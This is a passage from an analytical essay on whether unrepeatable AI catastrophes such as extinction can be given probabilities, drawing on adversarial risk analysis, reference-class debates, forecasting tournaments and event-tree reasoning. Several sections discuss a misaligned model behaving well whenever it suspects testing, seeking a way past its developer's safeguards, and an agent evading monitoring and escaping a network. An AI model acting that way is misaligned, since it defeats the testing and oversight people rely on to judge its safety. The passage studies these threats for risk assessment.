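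They also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the terrorist can research both plans, because there is then a 28 percent chance that he won't attack. This is wrong if risk means expected deaths. The attacks that go ahead always succeed, so without defences the expected number of deaths would rise from 600,000 to 720,000.

Their most useful example shows that a record of past attacks can mislead even if it is accurate. The defender sees only the bottom row of this table and concludes that she should defend against A:

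| Successful attacks | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| By elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| By ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Total | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B is easier for both kinds of attacker. Its overall success rate is low only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts at it. If better defences against A cause everyone to switch to B, each kind of attacker will succeed about twice as often as before. An AI developer could make the same mistake if she counts how often each method has worked on her model without knowing which methods the most skilled attackers tried.

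Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do take terrorists' knowledge into account. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox 2011) answers that analysts can't take into account knowledge they don't have. That is true, but they can still assign probabilities to what the terrorist might know. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the terrorist can research neither plan, a 30 percent chance that he can research only B, and a 20 percent chance that he can research both. Defending against B then leads to about 152,000 expected deaths and dividing the defences leads to about 132,000, so she should divide them. If she instead gave 80 percent to his being able to research neither and 10 percent to each of the other possibilities, defending against B would lead to about 100,000 expected deaths and dividing the defences to about 125,000,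 so she should defend against B.

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) developed this approach by combining statistical risk analysis with game theory. *Adversarial risk analysis* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2022) describes how an analyst states her beliefs about an opponent's goals, abilities, probabilities and way of reasoning, then solves the problem from his side. Because she is uncertain about him, the result is a probability for each action he might take. David Banks, who worked on both papers, was also on the committee that had criticised DHS, so at least one member did not object to attack probabilities as such.

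Adversarial risk analysis produces attack probabilities as outputs, as the committee demanded, but these are still credences. They depend on beliefs about the opponent that may be no easier to check than a direct guess at the probabilities. The minimax rule needs less information, but neither method accounts for an attack the defender hasn't thought of.

The dispute therefore supports R2 as a warning about records and direct estimates, but it doesn't show that attacks have no probabilities. Brown and Cox themselves say that analysts can model what an attacker may learn, and they criticize DHS for not having done so.

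### When the system is the adversary

The attacker may also be the AI system itself. Christiano divides catastrophic failures into benign and malign ones. In a benign failure, a system meets a situation it can't handle and behaves erratically, or in a way that serves an outside attacker. Christiano compares these failures to security vulnerabilities and accepts that they could threaten humanity's survival when the stakes are high enough, but he doesn't think it necessary or possible to eliminate them in the worst case.

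In a malign failure, the system remains competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended. Christiano considers these failures less likely but more dangerous, because they consistently favour the system's goals over people's. The boundary isn't always clear. If a developer builds a very capable system to predict what people want and then search for the best way to provide it, a small error in the prediction could lead the system to work hard against those people.

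A system like this could choose when to fail. Current models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Suppose a model with a harmful goal behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and completes a million test tasks without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate on such tasks is probably below 3 in a million. That bound doesn't apply to its behaviour when it believes nobody is watching. Drawing the test tasks from real use would help only if the model couldn't tell the tests from real use.

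Christiano is nevertheless more hopeful about detecting malign failures than benign ones. A malign failure requires intelligence, and training makes a model intelligent only in the parts that affect its performance on the training data. The parts that would plan a disaster should therefore be active during training, even if they never cause a failure there. Developers who could interpret a model's internals might find those parts using ordinary data. He warns, however, that if developers repeatedly train away the problems they detect, the remaining problems could all be undetectable to them.

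### Different reasons for assuming the worst

Alignment researchers often assume things will go as badly as possible, and an adversary is only one reason to do so. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris distinguishes several other reasons, which have different implications for the critic's argument.

One reason to adopt a worst-case standard is generality. The inventors of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate privately, assumed that an eavesdropper could read every message, though they didn't believe this was usually true. A method that works under that assumption also works under milder ones. If no method had worked, they would have learned that they had to keep eavesdroppers out in some other way. Someone can therefore adopt a worst-case standard without any view about how likely the worst case is.

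Other reasons depend on probabilities. A researcher may work on unusually bad scenarios because she can make the most difference there. In the simple model Shlegeris uses, the same amount of progress changes the chance of disaster about 25 times as much when that chance is 50 percent as when it is 1 percent or 99 percent. Someone who expects AI to go fairly well should then concentrate on scenarios that are worse than she expects. Or she may try to rule out many unlikely problems, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels training data. Small risks can add up, as they do for an airplane with 100 catastrophic failure conditions. People also tend to be too optimistic about their plans, which is a reason to raise risk estimates rather than abandon them. A critic could accept all these reasons and still hold that catastrophe targets are about probability.

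Shlegeris thinks researchers often confuse facing an adversary with drawing at random from a mostly bad set. A misaligned AI would look for a way past its developer's safeguards, but the training process that produced it wasn't aimed at producing a misaligned one. If half the models that training could produce were safe, the developer would have roughly a 50 percent chance of getting a safe one.

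Suppose that training has a 2 percent chance of producing a model that would cause a catastrophe if it could, and that such a model could get past the developer's safeguards in any of ten ways. If the developer blocks nine of them and the model can find the tenth, the risk is still 2 percent. Improving the training so that it produces such models half as often would reduce the risk to 1 percent.

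## Catastrophes that cannot be repeated

Even when no adversary is involved, defenders of the contrast can rely on R3, the premise that an unrepeatable catastrophe allows no repeated trials. They infer that human extinction from AI has no rate. Whether it can still have a probability depends on what probabilities are.

### Frequencies, tendencies and bets

Richard von Mises tried to base the whole theory of probability on long-run frequencies. On this view, an event that belongs to no series of trials has no probability. In *On Individual Risk*, a survey of what it could mean to give one person or event a probability, Dawid (2014) regards von Mises's theory as largely of historical interest.

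This requires more than anyone can observe. A million coin tosses give the share of heads so far, and the observer has to assume that this share would approach a fixed value if the tosses went on forever. Someone who refuses to assume this can't be sure that a coin has a probability of landing heads either.

A long-run frequency can also be the wrong probability for a first event. Dawid describes an urn that starts with one red ball and one green ball. Each person draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same colour. Because early draws change later ones, the share of red draws can settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, with every value equally likely. Even if it settled at 80 percent, the first draw would have had a 1 in 2 chance of being red. The long-run rate of AI catastrophes might likewise differ from the risk posed by the first system able to cause one, since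 people would design later systems in response to what the first one did.

One alternative treats probability as a propensity, a physical tendency like arsenic's tendency to kill anyone who swallows it. An unrepeatable event could have a propensity, but Dawid finds little guidance on how to measure one except by counting outcomes in repeated trials.

Another alternative is credence, which people usually explain through betting odds. After the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, Barack Obama said it had been a "55/45 situation", because nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there. Bin Laden either was in the building or wasn't, so the 55 percent described what people knew.

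Someone who bets on extinction can't collect if she wins. She can instead take money now and repay it only if humanity survives to an agreed date. If she thinks extinction has a 10 percent chance by then, receiving $90 now and repaying $100 if humanity survives is a fair bet, ignoring interest. We can infer her credence from the terms she considers fair, but not whether she has good reasons for it.

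### Which past cases count

Forecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened, so they face the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, explains that an event's probability can change depending on how we classify it. He argues that versions of this problem affect theories based on propensity and credence, among others, although philosophers mostly see it as a problem for frequency theories. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that calling a probability a credence doesn't solve the problem, because we still need to know which objective considerations should constrain it.

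Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, repeat a philosophers' puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only ten paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred was the only Canadian scout there. The chance that he failed to pay is 99 percent if we go by the whole crowd, 10 percent if we go by the scouts and 33 percent if we go by the Canadians.

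These figures happen to show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes 11, but only ten people paid in total, so someone who paid was both, and Alfred is the only Canadian scout. If 20 people had paid, the figures would not settle whether Alfred was one of them. The three estimates would be 98, 10 and 33 percent, with no obvious rule for choosing between them. The most specific group, Canadian scouts, would not help because it contains only Alfred.

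### A reoffending score is also about one person

Like forecasts of extinction, some probabilities used in courts and hospitals concern events that cannot be repeated. A program called COVR estimates how likely someone is to become violent, and experts can use its estimates in hearings about committing a person to psychiatric care. A typical result might be a 26 percent chance of a violent act in the next several months. Those months happen only once, and the person will either be violent or not.

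Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. Suppose Karl has failed 10 percent of his other exams, and 40 percent of other students fail statistics. Both figures are frequencies in groups that Karl belongs to, and neither is obviously his own risk of failing. Measuring more about him doesn't settle the matter, because the group who match him shrinks until he is the only one left. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, describes the consequence for medicine, where valid methods that use different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks.

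Dawid also criticises an attempt to give individual risks a margin of error. For a card game that a player wins 75 percent of the time, the method gave a range of 12 to 99 percent for a single deal. But the player either wins or loses that deal, so a range of success rates doesn't describe it. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at "1 to 10 percent" may be reporting how much experts disagree or how unsure she is of her model, but she can't be reporting a range of extinction rates, because there is only one future.

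Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, give such scores a meaning without assuming that anyone has a true individual probability. They use a model's scores to simulate an outcome for each person, so that someone with a score of 0.3 has a 30 percent chance of the outcome in the simulation. Then they ask whether an auditor could tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones. The model passes if

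|P(A accepts a real case) − P(A accepts a simulated case)| ≤ ε, for every test A in a stated set,

where ε is a small tolerance.

Suppose that half of a hospital's patients are certain to survive for five years and half are certain to die, but no feasible test can separate them. A score of 50 percent for everyone passes, although no patient's real chance is 50 percent. A stricter auditor can ask to see each person's score, to try the program on patients she chooses, or to read its code. Dwork and colleagues show that passing tests that use the scores is closely related to multicalibration, a fairness criterion. It requires that, within each of many overlapping groups, about 30 percent of the people who score 30 percent have the outcome, and similarly for every other score.

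This works poorly for very rare events, even repeatable ones. If one AI deployment in a billion ends in catastrophe, a model that assigns every deployment a zero probability of catastrophe passes with any tolerance down to 10⁻⁹, because its simulated outcomes differ from the real ones in only one case in a billion. A tolerance strict enough for hospital patients would therefore allow a model that misses every catastrophe.

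### What many predictions make possible

Unlike someone forecasting extinction, a fairness auditor has many people's outcomes. Roth and Tolbert show how this helps when two models disagree. Suppose one model gives each of 1,000 patients a 30 percent chance of returning to hospital, and another gives each a 50 percent chance. If 480 return, the hospital can reject the first model's scores for these patients and correct them. Two models can't both keep matching the data while disagreeing substantially about many people, because the auditor can use the people they disagree about as a new reference class.

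With one patient, this is impossible. His return is only 1.7 times as likely on the second model's score as on the first's, and his not returning is only 1.4 times as likely on the first's as on the second's. Roth and Tolbert conclude that making many predictions reduces the reference class problem but doesn't solve it for any one individual.

This distinguishes the two fields better than the claim that unique events have no probability does. Both fields use single-case probabilities, but fairness researchers can correct theirs as a set.

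A critic can reply that forecasters make many predictions too. Dawid's definition of calibration doesn't require the events to be alike. A forecaster might predict an election, a storm and an exam result, and over a long series, the share of events that happen should be close to the average of her probabilities. This test is weak by itself, because someone who always announces a 50 percent chance of rain will pass if it rains every second day. She will fail if a judge checks only the odd days, when it rains every time or never. Dawid explains that two forecasters with the same information must eventually agree on their probabilities if both pass every such check that the information allows.

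So the population that R1 requires could be a person's forecasts, including her forecast about extinction. But this supports her probability of extinction only if her success at forecasting elections and storms is evidence of her skill at forecasting extinction.

### The case against extinction forecasts

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider three ways of justifying a forecast to a sceptic: past cases, a reliable theory, or the forecaster's judgment. They argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

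People have proposed reference classes for extinction from AI, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. But they call the lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind". Their scale starts with coin tosses, followed by car accidents, for which an insurer's estimate might vary by 20 percent depending on the records used. Political events such as a country leaving the eurozone are further along, and extinction from AI is further still.

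Narayanan and Kapoor also find theories an inadequate basis for estimating the risk. Some researchers, for example, predict when AI will match people by estimating how many calculations the human brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these predictions tenuous, and point out that the predictions don't address whether people would lose control of AI.

That leaves judgment as the basis for estimating the risk. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 and tried over several months to persuade each other.

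| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Skilled forecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that the highest and lowest of these figures differ at least a hundredfold. The two medians differ only about eightfold. The tournament took place almost four years ago, and AI has changed greatly since then, so the figures are better evidence of how much informed people can disagree than of what they believe now.

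Waiting until 2100 will hardly settle the disagreement. Survival would be weak evidence for the lower forecast, because it is only 1.13 times as likely with a 0.38 percent risk as with a 12 percent risk. If humanity didn't survive, nobody could score the forecasts.

### Whether anyone could notice an exaggerated risk

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we can't tell empirically whether a forecaster with a good record exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never announces less than 1 percent. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises a forecaster when something she thought very unlikely happens, they calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the more accurate forecaster scored better. Under the Brier score, which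 averages the squared errors, it would take around a trillion.

That conclusion is too strong. The figure of 100 million assumes the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same events under the logarithmic score, luck affects both scores alike and about 100,000 forecasts are enough. The two people disagree only about events with a true probability below 1 percent, which make up one event in 100. A judge who looked only at those events would need a little over 1,000 forecasts, by the same reasoning that Roth and Tolbert apply to two models.

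Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1 percent chance, another gives each a one-in-a-million chance, and none of them happens. By the rule of three, the judge can reject the first forecaster's figure with 95 percent confidence. Confirming the second forecaster's figure would take about three million events. So a judge can catch someone who exaggerates the risk of dam failures if there are enough dams. She can't do this for extinction because there is no set of 300 comparable events. The scoring argument therefore adds little to the argument about reference classes.

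Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score rewards caution, because the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens is infinite. Such caution isn't necessarily a bias. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or one in a million, her average is about 0.5 percent, close to the high end of her range. That average is the right number for calculating expected harm.

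### Replies in favour of the numbers

A supporter of forecasting can answer that people who avoid numbers still rely on estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restricting AI development partly because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. That belief requires comparing the risk under two policies, and they have no more past cases to go on than forecasters do.

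Numbers also make disagreements easier to examine. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another puts it at 10 percent. Each can say how much a large AI-enabled cyberattack would change their estimate, and how likely they think such an attack is. They could check those answers within a few years, although even a perfect record of predicting cyberattacks wouldn't confirm either estimate of extinction risk.

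Governments already receive probabilities for one-off events. Dawid mentions the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments and uses "extremely likely" for a probability of at least 95 percent and "likely" for at least 66 percent. These probabilities concern one planet, so they can't be frequencies. But climate scientists can draw on physical theories and long records, support that Narayanan and Kapoor find missing for AI.

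Their complaint is about politics as much as probability. They think a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on an estimate it can't justify to those people. They say they have no objection in principle to probabilities for unique events, and that AI forecasts could improve. R3 claims a difference in kind, so two of the best-known critics of extinction forecasts do not support it.

### Trying several reference classes

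Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, takes the opposite approach and collects many reference classes for the risk from superhuman AI. The estimates of extinction over 50 years include the following:

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out because a more capable species appeared | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
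| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.9% |
| Incidents involving AI systems so far | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |

The risk of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. Freitas-Groff describes these figures as a rough starting point to adjust in light of other arguments.

The result depends heavily on the averaging method. For the species in the first row, the ordinary weighted average is 6.7 percent, but a geometric average, which gives less influence to the largest values, is 0.5 percent.

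The row for inventions depends on what we assume about the risk before looking at any history. Freitas-Groff uses a standard assumption, under which n threatening inventions and no extinctions give a risk of 0.5 ÷ (n + 1) for the next invention. That risk is 6.25 percent for a list of seven inventions and 0.61 percent for a list of 81. If we assumed instead that every level of risk was equally likely beforehand, the formula would be 1 ÷ (n + 2), and the list of seven would give 11 percent. We can't quickly correct the assumption from the historical record, because anyone able to make the list must have observed no extinctions.

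Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps answering the other with the comparison it favours. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For example, someone whose estimate is near 1 in 6 is probably giving weight to what humans did to other species.

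Dawid explains a result by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti that helps to judge whether a comparison is fair. Suppose a person regards a series of events as exchangeable, meaning that she has no reason to care about their order. She must then believe that they have a long-run frequency, and if she learned it, she should use it as the probability of each event. The events don't have to be identical. A teacher who knows nothing about her new students can treat their exam results as exchangeable even though some are abler than others. Once she learns that Karl is especially bright, she can't use the class's failure rate for him.

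Most people who forecast extinction from AI already believe that AI differs from earlier inventions, for example because it could pursue its own goals, so they can't treat it as just another invention. De Finetti's result explains why past frequencies don't determine their credence in extinction, though they can still have one.

### When the argument behind a number is wrong

Theory sometimes gives a much smaller number for a global disaster than any record could. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, warn that a calculated risk is only the risk on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If s is the chance that it is sound, r is the risk it gives and q is the risk if it is flawed, then the overall risk is

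s × r + (1 − s) × q.

Suppose that a safety report calculates a risk of 10⁻⁹. Its readers think there is a 0.1 percent chance that the argument fails, and a 0.1 percent chance of disaster if it does. The overall risk is then

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶,

about a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the report's own figure a hundred times smaller would change almost nothing. The term for a shared problem in Littlewood and Rushby's formula for two safety systems has the same effect.

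A 0.1 percent chance of failure is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that medical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all faced as much scrutiny as the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

Their main case is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Physicists calculated that one collider had less than a 2 × 10⁻⁹ chance a year of creating "strange matter", which might convert the whole planet into more of itself. The physicists' argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 percent, over a million times the calculated risk.

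This argument was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth having survived billions of years of natural particle collisions. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that anyone who asks the question must live on a planet that has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. When they corrected for this, the estimated risk from colliders fell to less than 10⁻¹² a year.

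Human extinction, whether caused by AI or anything else, would leave no one to record it, unlike any smaller disaster. Investigators can add an airliner crash to their records, but every record of extinction risks comes from people who survived them. A long series of survivals is therefore weaker evidence of safety than an equally long series of safe flights.

Ord and colleagues argue that an undiscovered mistake is more likely to have made the report's figure too low than too high, because almost any other value is larger than a calculated risk close to zero. They are right about the direction, but the size of the correction depends on q, and they admit that we have very little idea what value to give it. If q in the example were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the overall risk would be only 2 × 10⁻⁹. The formula is a reason not to treat 10⁻⁹ as established, but it doesn't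 produce a reliable replacement.

Several independent arguments can support a safety claim better than one very precise argument. Physicists argued that any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would quickly evaporate. They added that any that didn't evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, and that stable, uncharged ones would have destroyed certain stars that astronomers can still see. A developer could similarly support a claim about an AI model with tests of its behaviour, evidence from inside the model and limits on what it can reach. As with safeguards, these would help much less if they all relied on one assumption.

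The correction is compatible with the critic's view that catastrophe targets are limits on probability, but the probability it produces is a credence, or degree of belief. Retraction records can help estimate s, although nobody can rerun a single safety argument to count how often it is wrong.

### Learning about large disasters from small ones

When a catastrophe cannot be repeated, smaller events can sometimes take the place of repeated trials. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scientists can estimate the risk of extinction from an asteroid, although nobody has observed such an impact. Thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls as energy rises, and data from nuclear tests help to estimate how much energy it would take to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. The small impacts are a usable reference class because the same physics governs large ones.

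Even a pattern that fits the data well becomes unreliable when extended far enough. Suppose that accidents of some kind kill at least ten people 100 times a year, and that the frequency falls tenfold with each tenfold rise in deaths. Accidents that kill at least 1,000 people would then happen once a year, and accidents that kill at least eight billion would happen 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ times a year. If the frequency instead fell by a factor of 16 at each step, accidents that kill at least 1,000 would happen 0.4 times a year, which would be hard to distinguish from once a year in a short record. But the frequency for eight billion deaths would be 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, about 60 times lower.

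Freitas-Groff tried something similar with AI, fitting curves to past incidents and extending them to one that kills everyone. Freitas-Groff calls the result tenuous and a poor fit. The extrapolation is long, and small and global accidents may also have different causes. A small AI accident may result from a system misunderstanding its task, whereas a global one might require a system that plans ways around its operators. Such a system could avoid causing small incidents because they would warn people.

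Developers can also divide a catastrophe into steps, as engineers do with event trees. Suppose an agent attempts an unauthorised attack in 1 of 1,000 simulated runs, monitoring misses 1 attempt in 1,000, and 1 missed attempt in 1,000 escapes the developer's network. The product is 10⁻⁹ per run, or about one escape every three years at a million runs a day. Testers could measure each factor as an ordinary failure rate, and so estimate the probability of an event that had never happened.

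An error in any step carries into the estimate. The steps may not be independent, and the agent may behave differently when an attack would be real. The calculation also leaves out what happens after an escape, and no safe experiment could show how often people would regain control. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a risk estimate predicts the right number of smaller, more common disasters. A developer could check predictions about attempts and missed warnings in this way. If those predictions failed, she would know her model was wrong, but if they succeeded, the last and most important step would still be untested.

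Smaller AI failures give partial evidence about the risk of a global catastrophe. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the same causes produce both, which is an empirical question that can't be settled by a general argument about unrepeatable events.

Defenders have a better argument, based on the order of events. The first time an AI system is able to cause an irreversible disaster, its developer has to rely on safeguards that she has tested only on systems that could not cause one. After a crash, aviation engineers can fix that type of airplane and learn from later flights whether the fix works. An AI developer may get no second attempt, and even without a disaster, she has to start a new safety record whenever she replaces a model with a more capable one.

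We can put numbers on this worry with the formula for flawed arguments. Suppose that, with the safeguards on existing systems, the probability of a disaster over a deployment is one in a million. The developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that this figure won't carry over to the new system, and a 50 percent chance of disaster if it doesn't. The overall risk is then about 5 percent, and more testing on the old systems would barely change it. She can reduce it by finding out whether the figure carries over, or by giving the new system fewer ways to do irreversible harm. If she decides not to deploy until the overall risk is below 1 percent, she has set a limit on a probability, but that probability is her own credence, which she can't check by counting failures.
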